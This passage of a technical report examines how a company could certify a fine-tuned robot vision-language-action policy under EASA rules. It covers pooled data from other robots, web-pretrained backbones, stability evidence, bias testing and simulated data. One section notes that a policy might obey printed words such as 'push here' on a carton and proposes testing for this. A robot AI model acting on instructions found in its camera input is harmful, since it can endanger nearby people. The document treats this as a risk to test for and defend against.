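EASA's guidance on transfer learning, which covers fine-tuning, is a closer match for a new pool or a new base model than any of the four cases. Nearly all the data and learning objectives apply under that guidance, and the version of the starting model needs particular attention. If the company moves to a newer base model, it can probably keep its requirements, its description of the store and its local demonstrations. But it has good reason not to adopt every new release, because each time it has to repeat the fine-tuning, measure again where the trained policy takes the arm, and restart the test count. The 18,400 trials can't count toward the new total because they measured the failure rate of a different policy.

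Updating a data pool doesn't change a policy that has finished training, but the update may reveal defects in the older data, as when DROID's maintainers described their original camera calibrations as noisy. The company should subscribe to the release notes of every source, check each reported defect against its frozen snapshot, and decide whether the defect could affect a safety requirement. With a closed model, it can do this only if the supplier disclosed which dataset versions it used.

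### What can be recovered later

Some missing information can be recovered from the recordings. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) estimated camera positions from the images in 20 DROID scenes and was accurate in 14. DROID's maintainers have recalculated calibrations for about 36,000 demonstrations, fewer than half of the successful ones. The Qwen team used the joint angles to calculate where each gripper should be and compared this with the logged position. The comparison exposed data sets that used different angle conventions for the same model of robot, and the team could correct many such errors instead of discarding the data.

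Other information survives only if somebody kept the originals. A common copy of DROID has video at 320 by 180 pixels. *DROID 1.0.1* could double the width and height because the raw recordings still existed. Frames that a developer deleted to save space can be recovered only from an earlier copy. *ABot-M0* (2026) discarded demonstrations that didn't specify how they represented rotation, which the original laboratory could have recorded in one word.

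Later review cannot recover information that the sensors never captured. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* describes robots that chose the correct arm only half the time, no better than chance. Their accuracy rose to 100% once the demonstrations included looking for the information that decided the choice. In the parts store, an operator standing in the aisle might stop the arm because a colleague is approaching behind a rack, out of the cameras' view. The recording would show the arm stopping for no visible reason. Unless the operator made a note at the time, a later reviewer will probably mistake the stop for an idle pause and filter out one of the few demonstrations of careful behaviour.

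## Showing that other robots' data represent the robot being certified

Even if the parts-store company obtained complete records for every pooled demonstration, nearly all of the demonstrations would still show some other robot. EASA judges representativeness against the operational design domain (ODD) of one component, and the company's ODD has rows for its own gripper camera, its arm's posture and the boxes in its store. A recording of a different arm sorting fruit on a laboratory table has no proper value in several of those rows.

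EASA describes a test in which a function takes in a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. The applicant checks that this probability is high for suitable data and low for unsuitable data. Any function that passed this check would probably return a low probability for most of the pool, because the images show a different robot's arm. The company could instead claim only that the pool represents whatever doesn't depend on the robot, such as how cardboard looks in poor light. It would then have to show that the remaining differences do no harm.

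### Differences that affect safety

Some differences, such as the colour of the arm, may confuse a policy without making it dangerous. Others change what a movement does to somebody standing nearby. The examples here are invented:

| Difference | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The pool's arms reach 0.8 m, the store's arm 1.3 m | A sweep that stayed above a laboratory table extends into the aisle |
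| Speed and braking | The store's arm moves twice as fast | The arm starts to brake too late |
| Gripper and load | A box sticks out 30 cm beyond the gripper | The gripper keeps its distance from a person but the box does not |
| Camera position | The pool's cameras looked down on a table, the store's camera is on the gripper | The box hides the person |
| Action units | Some sources record positions, others velocities | A command meant as a small step causes a long one |

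Stopping distance shows how a good demonstration can become a bad one. If an arm moves at speed *v*, starts braking after a delay *t* and then slows at a rate *a*, it travels

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stands still. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, an arm moving at half a metre a second needs about 16 centimetres. At one metre a second it needs 45. The operator of the slower arm could safely wait until the gripper was 30 centimetres from an obstacle, but a policy that copied this timing on the faster arm would hit it.

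### Where other robots' data helped

O'Neill and colleagues ran 3,600 trials on six robots in 2023 and found that pooling data from different robots mostly helped laboratories with little data of their own. RT-1-X, a small policy trained on data from nine kinds of arm, beat the laboratories' own methods on four of five small data sets. On a robot with plenty of data, it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 92% for the same network trained only on that robot's data.

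A much larger model, RT-2-X, reached 91% there. On skills recorded only with a different robot, it also raised the same robot's success rate from 27.3% to 75.8%. When the data set containing those skills was left out of training, the rate was 42.8%, so much of the gain probably came from the other robot's demonstrations. But the team didn't test robots that were absent from the training data, and gave no criterion for predicting when transfer will occur, which the parts-store company would need.

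Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) come closer to supplying this evidence in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations per task from the target robot plus demonstrations from other robots, and separately varied the camera view, the appearance of the scene, and the shape of the arm and gripper. In simulation, the success rate rose steadily with more varied views and scenes, but only from 42% to 44% with more varied arms and grippers.

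Pairing worked better for differences in shape. The researchers recorded the same task on two robots, with the same objects in the same places, so that the policy could learn how one robot's movements correspond to the other's. On real arms, adding paired demonstrations to a large unpaired pool improved success by 22.5% on average. Policies whose only data from other robots came from BRIDGE, one of the data sets in the pool, never succeeded. The company could borrow an arm that is common in the pool and record the same few hundred box moves on both machines.

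The gripper also mattered in Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*. In simulation, a policy was trained on 3,000 demonstrations per task from three robots and 50 from the target robot, and was also trained to predict features such as the gripper's path through the image. For two target robots whose gripper appeared in the larger set, this policy often matched or beat one whose training data included 900 demonstrations from the target robot. It did much worse than that policy when the target robot's gripper was missing from the larger set. All the simulated robots used the same commands and controller, so the experiment left out one of the main differences between real robots.

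Recordings of people can also substitute for other robots' data, to a limited extent. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, recorded people for three to five hours per task with head and wrist cameras. Adding these recordings raised a robot's success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen from 32% to 71%, and its accuracy at sorting eggs by colour from 57% to 78%. The gains appeared only when the model had already learned from varied robot data. For clearing a table, recordings of people and of a different arm both helped, but neither helped as much as data from the target robot.

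*HumanScale* (2026) reports that pretraining on first-person human video worked better than pretraining on the same amount of robot data, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Its model predicts future video as well as actions, so the result may not hold for an ordinary VLA.

The cheapest useful data may come from the company's own arm doing other jobs. In *EgoX* (2026), adding other robots' demonstrations to human ones improved performance under familiar conditions in five of six comparisons. Then adding the target robot's demonstrations of other tasks improved performance under unfamiliar conditions in all six.

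### The same arm, bought twice

Data from one robot arm may not represent even another arm of the same model. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) recorded the commands for one movement on a Franka arm, then replayed them on that arm and on another of the same type. The average position error was 6.3 millimetres on the first arm and 32.6 millimetres on the second. A policy trained on the first arm to lift a box onto a desk succeeded 98% of the time on that arm and 18% of the time on the second. Wear, manufacturing differences and even cable tension can change how far an arm moves in response to a command.

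The proposed remedy is to train the policy on how far the gripper actually moved rather than on the command that moved it. A small linear model then converts each desired movement into a command for the particular arm. Fitting this model takes less than a minute of random movements. With it, success on the second arm rose to 84%. A policy trained only on data from another make of arm, the UR5, swept a cloth across a table in 92% of attempts on the Franka. It never succeeded when trained on the UR5's commands instead.

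This is a good way to remove one difference from the table, but the adapter keeps adjusting while the robot works. EASA doesn't yet accept components that learn in service, so the company might have to freeze the adapter after calibration and test how well the frozen version handles a 15-kilogram box. If the company later buys a second arm, the 3,000 local demonstrations from the first will count as another robot's data for the second, and the company should repeat at least some of the tests.

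### Where more data made robots worse

Adding data can also reduce performance. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) started with Open X-Embodiment and added other sources one at a time. Success fell to 73.8% after adding more real-robot data and to 72.1% after adding simulated data. A further source raised it by three points, but the policy trained on Open X-Embodiment alone still performed best.

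*VLAFlow* (2026) found a similar tendency with about 5,000 hours of mixed robot data when the model learned only to predict actions. Training it on language and on predicting what would happen next reduced the problem. *HiMoE-VLA* (2025) turned the loss into a gain by letting different parts of the network specialise in different kinds of data. Because the same pool of data can help one model and harm another, the company can infer little about its own model from results on somebody else's.

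In a small experiment in *EWAM* (2026), a policy trained on 90 robot demonstrations succeeded 70% of the time. Replacing 30 of them with human demonstrations reduced this to 40%, or to 60% if the model had also been pretrained on human data. The replacement both removed robot demonstrations and added human ones, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

*Where Do Human-to-Robot Transfer Gains Come From?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretraining on 5,000 carefully selected human recordings beat pretraining on all 40,000 by 4.29 percentage points. But 5,000 recordings chosen largely at random also beat the full set, by 3.69 points. With three training runs each, the 95% interval for the benefit of careful selection ran from −13 to +14 points. Because a gain like this can easily mislead, an assessor should ask how many times a developer repeated the training before accepting a claim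 of transfer.

### What success rates leave out

These transfer experiments score success, accuracy or progress at a task, none of which shows whether other robots' data made a robot safer.

A humanoid policy called *HEX* (2026) comes closest to the parts store. Its developers pretrained it on data from seven kinds of humanoid and tested, among other tasks, whether a walking robot stopped when a person or cart crossed its path. The robot succeeded in all 12 trials, but with so few trials the true failure rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. The score also doesn't include the distance at which the robot stopped. The developers noticed slight lag or stuttering in large models on tasks needing quick reactions, which would lengthen the stopping distance.

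Two benchmarks measure unsafe behaviour directly. *SafeStage* (2026) evaluates four policies for the DROID robot set-up and counts "unsafe success", in which the robot follows the instruction but breaks a safety requirement. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measures contact force, the tilt of held objects and how far the robot moves things it should leave alone. On LIBERO's simulated tasks, policies that almost always succeeded still differed on these measures. Neither benchmark compares the same policy trained with and without other robots' data, and no published study appears to have made that comparison for how close the robot comes to people.

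The company could run a smaller version of this test itself by fine-tuning two models on the same local demonstrations, one starting from the downloaded VLA and the other from a backbone with no robot training. It would then count how often each model broke the half-metre rule near dummies. A lower count would not by itself show that a model had learned to keep its distance, because a model that cannot reliably pick up a box might also seldom approach a dummy.

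### Shortcuts in fragmented pools

Pooling data sets can create errors that none of them would cause alone. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three reached for a can of coke, as in a task from a different part of the pool. They had apparently learned to choose the task from how the scene looked and ignore the instruction.

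The cause is the way laboratories record data. Each uses a few camera positions and a few tasks, and shares hardly any with the others. The view therefore reveals the laboratory, and the laboratory reveals the likely task. For two data sets of equal size with nothing in common, Xing and colleagues calculate the strength of this link as

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

Here *u* is a factor that should determine the action, such as the instruction, and *v* is one that should not, such as the viewpoint. *C* is the total variety of both factors within each data set, measured as entropy in bits and added across the sets. If each set has one task and one viewpoint, *C* is 0 and the link is 1, so the task can be predicted exactly from the viewpoint. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each set, *C* is 8 and the link falls to a third.

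The link falls to zero only if the same tasks and viewpoints appear in both sets. More variety within each set isn't enough, because each viewpoint still belongs to only one of them. The formula also assumes that tasks and viewpoints vary independently within each set. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but used each one for only one task, one policy's success on new combinations dropped to zero.

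They then tried remedies on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and target object. With the pairings swapped, it succeeded 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both positions raised the success rate to 75% and removed the shortcut. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other position raised the rate to 55%. Using software to swap objects between images also weakened the shortcut but did not eliminate it.

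The parts-store company could accidentally build a shortcut into its own data. Suppose it stages all 300 encounters with people in one aisle, over two days, with colleagues in orange vests. The policy might learn to keep its distance in that aisle, or from orange vests, and treat a visitor in a grey coat elsewhere as part of the background. The company should stage encounters in every aisle, with people in varied clothing, and record ordinary work in the same places with nobody nearby. It should then test the policy on combinations of aisle and clothing left out of training.

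Xing and colleagues did not identify which shortcuts policies learn from a data pool as large as Open X-Embodiment, and their experiments on real robot arms were small. The company therefore has no list of known shortcuts to check and has to look for them by swapping conditions one at a time.

### Counting foreign demonstrations at a discount

It is tempting to give other robots' demonstrations partial credit. Statisticians have a formula for the effective size of a sample whose members carry different weights *w*:

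$$n_{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose the company gives each of its 3,000 local demonstrations a weight of 1 and each of a million foreign ones a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to 3,000 + 1,000 = 4,000, and their squares add up to 3,000 + 1 = 3,001. The effective sample size is 4,000²/3,001, or about 5,330. The pool seems to have added the equivalent of 2,330 local demonstrations.

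The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If the observations are independent and equally variable, the average of this weighted sample is as precise as an ordinary average of 5,330 observations. However precise it is, the weighted average is a biased estimate of the store's average if the two groups have different true averages. Suppose a person is within a metre of the gripper in 3% of box moves in the store and in none of the pool's recordings. The pool holds a quarter of the total weight, so the weighted estimate would be about 2.25%. That is 0.75 percentage points too low, an error more than twice the standard error from the local data alone (about 0.31 points).

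The number also doesn't measure how much a network learns from the data, because a network doesn't average its demonstrations. From a million demonstrations on other robots, it may learn to grasp almost anything but learn nothing about people. The weights here also differ from the mixing weights used in training, which a developer chooses because they produce a better policy.

The effective size depends heavily on the weight of 0.001, for which the company has no evidence. It would be about 3,200 with a weight of 0.0001 and about 54,500 with 0.01. In theory, a recording's weight should be the probability of its conditions in the store divided by their probability in the pool. That ratio is zero for a recording that shows a gripper the store will never use. If the pool has no recordings of a hand in a shelf, changing the weights cannot make up for their absence.

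### Treating the pool as a starting point

The company could instead drop the claim that other robots' data represent its own robot. Every network begins training with some set of weights, often random numbers, and those don't have to represent a parts store. On this view, pretraining only supplies better starting weights. Local demonstrations teach the policy its job, and local tests show whether the policy learned it. The argument fits under EASA's objective LM-02, where the applicant records how it sets the model's initial parameters. The bound from test data also holds for any fixed policy, however its developers made it.

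But a pretrained policy, unlike one with random weights, can already do things. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that made good progress on several real-robot tasks before any task-specific fine-tuning. Such abilities may also outlast local training, as the title of *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) suggests. For example, if the pretraining data came from a laboratory that taught its robot to put objects into an outstretched hand, the robot in the store could swing a 15-kilogram box towards a colleague who holds out a hand to steady a rack.

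Local tests could easily miss this. If the gesture occurs once in 50,000 box moves, there is a 69% chance that 18,400 representative trials won't include it. At 500 moves a day, it would happen in the store about once every 100 days.

A defender of the starting-point view can reply that rare situations are a problem for every learned policy. A policy trained only on local demonstrations would also be unprepared for the outstretched hand, and nobody could predict its response. Proving that the pool is representative wouldn't help much either, because a representative pool would contain the gesture just as rarely.

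The reply is right about representativeness, and the company can reasonably stop trying to prove that the pooled data represent its robot. But the danger remains, because a pretrained policy may respond to the hand with a practised, purposeful movement where a policy without pretraining might only hesitate. So the company needs evidence about which behaviours remain from pretraining.

*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) aims to preserve old abilities, but its test is usable here. It tests the fine-tuned policy on the new task and on other tasks the original model could do. The company could do the same with dummies in place of people, choosing tasks from the pool that involve handing something to, reaching towards or following someone. If the arm still performs them, the company could retrain it with demonstrations of the correct response,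 or rely on a separate device to stop it. Choosing the tasks requires knowing what the pool contains, so the buyer of a closed model would have to get a list from the supplier or guess.

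## Dealing with a vision-language model pretrained on web data

The supplier of a VLA can list the robot data it used, if it wants to. It usually can't list the backbone's training data, because another organisation trained the backbone. The parts-store company is even further removed from that data. Both firms can test the backbone, but they can't audit the data it was trained on.

### What the backbone contributes

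The action head uses the backbone's features to tell objects apart, so it can't respond differently to a gloved hand and a cardboard flap if both produce the same features. Fine-tuning can correct this only if it also changes the backbone and the demonstrations include cases where the difference matters.

*RoboAlign* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) compares VLAs built from differently trained backbones using the same robot data and procedure. The backbones stayed frozen, so the robot data changed only the action head. Some backbones had first gone through an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate predictions of a robot's movements. This round used less than 1% more data, yet performance rose by 17.5% on LIBERO and more than doubled on a real robot. A robot maker may never learn of such a choice in the backbone's training, although it affects what the arm does.

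Kim and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model, to write questions and answers about robot images, which they then used as training data. An assessor who traced an error to one of those answers would find that it came from another model with undisclosed training data.

### What outsiders can learn about the web data

Developers disclose much more about the training data of some backbones than others. Google's documentation for PaliGemma, the backbone of π0 and π0.5, names the data sets, but the main one, WebLI, is not public. The technical report on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL gives a total of about four trillion tokens (the small pieces of text or image that a model processes) and describes the kinds of data, but Alibaba has not released them. The Allen Institute for AI published the data it collected for its Molmo models, but the standard versions of Molmo process images with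 CLIP, a network from OpenAI, which never released CLIP's training data.

In a guide for firms that build on other companies' models, Standard Intelligence says that developers usually disclose their training data in broad categories, without detailed source lists. The guide gives no counts, but the description fits PaliGemma and Qwen2.5-VL reasonably well.

European law requires somewhat more. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, providers name large public data sets, state the kinds of private, user and synthetic data they used, and list the top 10% of scraped internet domains by amount of content. They report sizes in wide bands, one of which runs from a million to a billion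 images.

The summary is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The parts-store company might learn from it that a developer scraped a certain photo site, but not whether any of the photos show a hand in a shelf, how many captions are wrong, or what came from the other 90% of domains.

The AI Act also requires model providers to give firms that build on their models some information about the origin and curation of the data. Most models under free and open-source licences are exempt from this duty, so a company that downloads an open model as its backbone may get less information than one that pays for a model. The company can still ask the supplier for this information, and could use the templates for documenting data sets and models in a draft from the US standards institute NIST.

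### Two routes through EASA's rules

Issue 02 of the concept paper allows applicants to reuse trained models, including open-source ones. Under RU-01, EASA asks the applicant to check documents and licences, evaluate the required development level, and compare the model's intended behaviour, operating conditions and performance with what the new application needs. This comparison is awkward for a backbone because its developer trained it to produce text about images, probably declared no ODD, and measured its performance on answering questions rather than controlling movement.

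RU-02 requires a functional analysis, which should confirm that the model suits the component's requirements and architecture. Under RU-03, the applicant identifies the model functions it won't use and prepares to deactivate them.

The remaining work depends on whether the applicant uses the model as bought or trains it further:

| Subject | Bought in and used unchanged | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
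| ODD (DA-03) | Must take account of the supplier's stated operating conditions | Must pay attention to parameters that differ from the original ODD |
| RU-02 and RU-03 | Apply | Apply to the starting model |
| Data collection, labelling, preparation and verification | Test data only | Training, validation and test data |
| Requirements for training (LM-02) | Do not apply | Apply |
| Bounds, training records, reproducibility and stability of learning (within LM-03 to LM-08, and LM-11) | Supplier's documents count if they are sufficient | Applicant must meet the objectives |
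| Tests of the trained model (LM-09, LM-10, LM-12 to LM-14) | Apply, unless the product includes a version verified on its target computer | Apply |

If the company installed the VLA unchanged, only its test data would go through data management. If it fine-tunes the model on 3,000 carefully recorded demonstrations, the full set of data and learning objectives applies, even though those demonstrations are the best-documented data the policy has learned from. The difference is justified because further training can change anything that the supplier's documents describe.

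The lighter route is also harder to exploit than it seems, because few VLA developers publish enough for the company to rely on their documents, and an unchanged VLA would probably fail the store's tests.

This account treats downloading and fine-tuning a VLA as what EASA calls transfer learning. It also assumes that the data objectives cover only data sets the applicant assembles. The wording supports this, since data management is supposed to deliver the data sets for "the rest of the learning assurance phases". Under a broader reading, the objectives would cover everything the policy learned from.

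The backbone remains a problem even under the narrower reading. The learning objectives still apply to the finished model, and EASA mentions credit from the starting model in transfer learning only for explainability. The company should agree on a reading with its assessor before it starts recording.

A frozen backbone falls between the two routes. EASA says that transfer learning commonly freezes a network's early layers, which detect things like edges and colours, and trains the final layers for the new task. ScaleVLA's developers froze the entire backbone. The company could argue that such a backbone is a bought-in part and that only the action head needs full learning assurance. Issue 02 doesn't settle whether this would be acceptable. The argument would not lower the required rigour either way. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that a learned element's assurance level is not reduced merely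 because the element is part of a larger system.

These rules may change. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 doesn't list reused models among the additions, but mefby reports the cautious opening to off-the-shelf language models described earlier. A company planning to use the lighter route should compare the reuse rules in the final Issue 03 with those above.

### Functions that nobody can switch off

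In ordinary software, an engineer can often disable an unused function by removing the code that calls it. Some parts of a VLA are separate enough to remove in a similar way. If the model has action heads for other robots, or an output layer for writing text, the company can delete them and use recorded inputs to check that the arm's movements stay exactly the same.

The abilities inside the backbone are harder to separate. Suppose the backbone learned from web data to read printed text and connect it with actions. The arm may need to read box labels, but it should not follow the words "push here" printed on a carton. Limiting staff to 40 fixed instructions wouldn't prevent this, because the printed words arrive through the camera.

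A simplified calculation shows the difficulty. Let *h* be the list of numbers that represents an image inside the network. A wanted response depends on how far *h* points in the direction *u*, and an unwanted one on how far it points in the direction *v*, where both directions have length 1. To remove the unwanted response, an engineer subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *v*, leaving *h*′. The wanted response then becomes

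$$u \cdot h' = u \cdot h - (u \cdot v)(v \cdot h)$$

If the directions are at right angles, *u* · *v* is 0 and the wanted response stays the same. If *u* · *v* is 0.6 and the unwanted signal has a strength of 1, the wanted response drops by 0.6. In a real network, each ability may use many directions in many layers, and nobody has a complete list of the abilities, let alone the directions.

The company could train the policy to ignore printed commands and then test it with text on boxes, shirts and signs. This would suppress its response to printed commands under the tested conditions. But it is not deactivation in the usual sense, so the company should report the suppression to the assessor as a restriction supported by tests.

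### Evidence that a buyer cannot repeat

The objectives on reproducible training (LM-07) and stability (LM-11) are a problem for a company that can't repeat the pretraining. EASA mentions replaced data points, labelling errors and the model's random starting weights among the sources of instability under LM-11. A fine-tuned VLA gets its starting weights from pretraining, so the company can't vary what may be the most important source of instability.

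Statisticians can split this variation into two parts. Let *Y* be the failure rate of the finished policy and *P* the pretraining run it started from. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid P)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid P])$$

The first part is the variation between fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model, averaged over pretrained models. The second is the variation between the average results of different pretrained models. The company can estimate the first part for the one model it has by repeating its fine-tuning, but this gives it no information about the second.

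Suppose failure rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points when the same pretrained model is fine-tuned repeatedly, and average failure rates vary with a standard deviation of 1 point across pretraining runs. The total standard deviation is √(0.2² + 1²), or about 1.02 points. A stability report based on fine-tuning alone would show only about a fifth of that.

Missing evidence about how a different pretraining run would have changed the policy matters little while the robot runs a single frozen policy, because only that policy can hurt anyone and its test results stay valid. The gap matters more when the supplier replaces the backbone, because the company has no basis for expecting the new policy to behave like the old one.

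### What survives fine-tuning

Experiments show that fine-tuning can erase some of what a model learned from web data, and how much it erases depends heavily on the training method. This makes the effects of the web data harder to predict than if fine-tuning kept or erased them completely. The experiments also mostly measure whether the model can still answer questions.

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports the most extreme loss. Fine-tuning the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL backbone on robot data alone cut its score from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are present in a picture. Mixing in general questions about images, at a one-to-one ratio with the robot data, didn't prevent the decline.

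The developers conclude that training on actions overwrites the features needed for such questions, but the score alone doesn't prove this. Random yes-or-no guesses would score far above 0.04%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have been able to tell whether an object was there.

*Actions as Language* (2025) kept much more, retaining over 85% of the backbone's performance on questions about images. It rewrote robot actions as text so that the new training data resembled the backbone's pretraining data. It then used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In more than 800 trials on real robots, the policy also handled some objects and instructions that were absent from its fine-tuning data.

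Other developers try to restore lost abilities after fine-tuning. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) merges the weights of a fine-tuned VLA with those of another model, without further training. In its simplest form, merging takes a weighted average of two networks. This could restore unwanted behaviour as well as useful knowledge. The merged policy is a new model, so the company would have to restart its test count.

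A robot policy can also lose one kind of ability and keep another. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* concerns policies that learn new tasks in succession. A policy that resists forgetting robot tasks could still become much worse at answering questions, so an assessor can't treat a poor score on questions as proof that an unwanted behaviour has gone.

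The company could check more directly whether knowledge from pretraining survives. It could photograph several hundred shelves with and without a hand in them, record the policy's internal features for each picture, and train a simple classifier on those features to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds on new pictures, the features still contain information about the hand. Only tests on the arm can show whether the policy uses that information.

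A model pretrained on web data can learn prejudice from it. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt, Agnew and colleagues had a simulated robot built on CLIP handle blocks that showed people's faces. When told to pack the "criminal" block, it chose blocks showing Black men about 10% more often than blocks showing white men. A photograph of a face can't show whether someone is a criminal, so the robot should have done nothing. The experiment used a frozen image network, and more thorough fine-tuning might weaken such associations or hide them.

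Nobody in the parts store would give that instruction, but the company should check whether the arm keeps the same distance from everyone. It would need about 2,300 encounters with each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. At 40 seconds each, the 4,600 encounters would take roughly 51 hours. Using dummies with varied skin tones, heights and clothing would make the test safer but less realistic.

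### Remedies and their costs

A backbone with open training data lets the company search for relevant pictures, check a sample of captions and find out whether a known defect affects its model. Open data doesn't make web photos representative of a parts store. The image network inside the backbone may also have been trained on undisclosed data, as Molmo's was, so the company would have to insist on open data for every component.

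Repeating the pretraining would still take a lot of computation. Under a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, or 7.2 × 10²² calculations for three billion parameters and four trillion tokens. A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about 50,000 hours, and a stability analysis with ten repetitions would need about 500,000. These figures exclude any earlier training of the backbone's language model.

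A smaller image network is easier to examine. Many policies for a single task use a network with about 11 million parameters, pretrained on the 1.28 million labelled photographs in the best-known ImageNet collection. At one photograph per second, one person could view them all in 356 hours, or about nine working weeks. A billion web images would take almost 32 years without a break. If the order system issues only 40 fixed instructions, the policy could receive a number from 1 to 40 and would not need a language model.

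With this option, the company gives up free-form instructions and probably some ability to handle unfamiliar stock. It might have to record more demonstrations whenever a new kind of packaging arrives. The option could still suit a store with a stable range of boxes, and the company should at least train a small policy for comparison before accepting a backbone it cannot audit.

Testing the backbone by itself is inexpensive, but the results are a poor guide to how well the robot will perform. Kim and colleagues compared several backbones trained specifically to reason about robot tasks. RoboBrain 2.0 had the highest reasoning scores, ahead of even GPT-4o on major benchmarks, yet it produced the worst robot policy in the comparison. A test of the backbone can still serve as a first filter. If the backbone can't find a gloved hand in pictures of the store's shelves, the company knows to check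 the finished policy for the same weakness.

The company can also treat the backbone as untrusted and make no safety claim that depends on it. EASA reasons similarly that AI tools in aviation organisations may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. Nobody can verify every aspect of a robot's movement before it happens, but a separate device can check the distance to a person. The company then has to buy and assure that device, and the arm will sometimes stop unnecessarily. The company still needs ordinary performance tests, because a robot could meet the safety requirement by staying stopped and never moving a box.

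## Using simulated and generated data as evidence

The parts-store company still has few recordings of people close to its arm, and it can't run hundreds of thousands of test encounters in the store. Software could supply more of both. A physics simulator calculates how a modelled robot and its surroundings would move, then draws what the cameras would see. A generative video model learns from recordings how scenes tend to change, then produces the images directly.

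What the company has to prove depends on how it uses the results:

| Use | Example in the parts store | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated demonstrations for training | 100 simulated box moves for each of the 81 combinations of a hand in a shelf | The simulated operator behaves correctly, and the policy does better in real tests |
| Simulated runs as test evidence | 5,000 simulated box moves with the finished policy | Simulated outcomes predict real ones for the conditions and failures in the claim |
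| Generated videos or trajectories for training | Videos of the arm handling a new kind of packaging | The events are physically possible, the recorded movements would cause them, and the policy does better in real tests |

Simulated and generated data should meet the strictest standard when used as test evidence. Real tests can still expose the effects of a bad training example, but a failure that a simulated test misses may go unnoticed until it causes an accident.

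### What EASA accepts

EASA allows synthetic data to fill gaps, and this data may come from models, virtual sensors or digital twins (models built to match a particular real object or place). The company could therefore fill its 81 combinations with 8,100 simulated demonstrations. It should count these separately from the real ones, because they show only that somebody modelled the condition.

Test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate. EASA gives the example of data at or beyond the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope. In the store, the equivalent might be data on someone stumbling into the path of a fast-moving robot arm.

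EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, fast models that approximate a slower, more detailed one, usually a physics calculation. All the data for a surrogate, including the test data, may come from the detailed model. The applicant must then establish the detailed model's accuracy (SU-01). EASA describes using a surrogate as "another step away from reality", and the applicant must also identify, document and mitigate the extra uncertainty this introduces (SU-02).

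A robot policy's job is to move boxes, not to reproduce a simulator's output, so it isn't a surrogate and the company can't use the exception to test it only in simulation. The two objectives are still useful if the company replaces a physics simulator with a faster learned one. EASA warns that strong discontinuities make a surrogate hard to define, and physical contact produces many of them. For example, a gripper that closes a few millimetres short of a box fails to lift it at all.

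### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, taught an arm and a humanoid six tasks, using 20 or 50 real demonstrations of each. They also simulated the tasks with similar objects and camera views, without trying to copy the real scenes exactly. Software cut a few human demonstrations in the simulator into segments, adapted the segments to new object positions and joined them. This typically produced 1,000 demonstrations per task for the humanoid and 10,000 for the arm.

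Policies trained only on real demonstrations succeeded 45.3% of the time on the real robots. Adding the matched simulation raised the average success rate to 81.1%. Adding only an older simulated data set, not made for these tasks, raised it to 76.8%, and adding both raised it to 83.2%.

Simulation also helped fill deliberate gaps in the real data, but more for one robot than the other. The researchers removed all real demonstrations with objects in the middle of the workspace, then tested the robots there. Simulated demonstrations that included the middle raised the humanoid's success rate from 43% to 100%, but the arm's only from 11% to 28%. A coverage table would have shown the gap as filled for both robots.

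The percentages are probably too high because the researchers tested three saved versions of each policy, with 10 to 36 trials per version, and reported the best result. If all three versions had a true success rate of 70%, the best of three ten-trial tests would average about 82%. This bias affects the comparison less, because the policies trained only on real data were scored the same way. Success on one task, closing a cabinet door, rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the gain from the matched simulation shrinks from about 36 percentage points to 25.

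The company would need to record how well the simulated camera was aligned and what share of the training examples came from simulation, because both made a large difference. Poor camera alignment cut the humanoid's success at moving a cup from 95% to 70%. Success on the same task was highest when 99% of the training examples were simulated, but fell to as little as 60% when the share was between 99.5% and 99.9%. *HyperSim* (2026) also sets the simulated share only slightly below 100%.

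These results support using simulation to supplement a small set of real demonstrations, but simulated data doesn't always help. In an experiment described earlier, adding it to Open X-Embodiment reduced success. Maddukuri and colleagues also note that deformable objects remain hard to simulate accurately, which is a problem for a store with film-wrapped boxes.

### Demonstrations made by a video model

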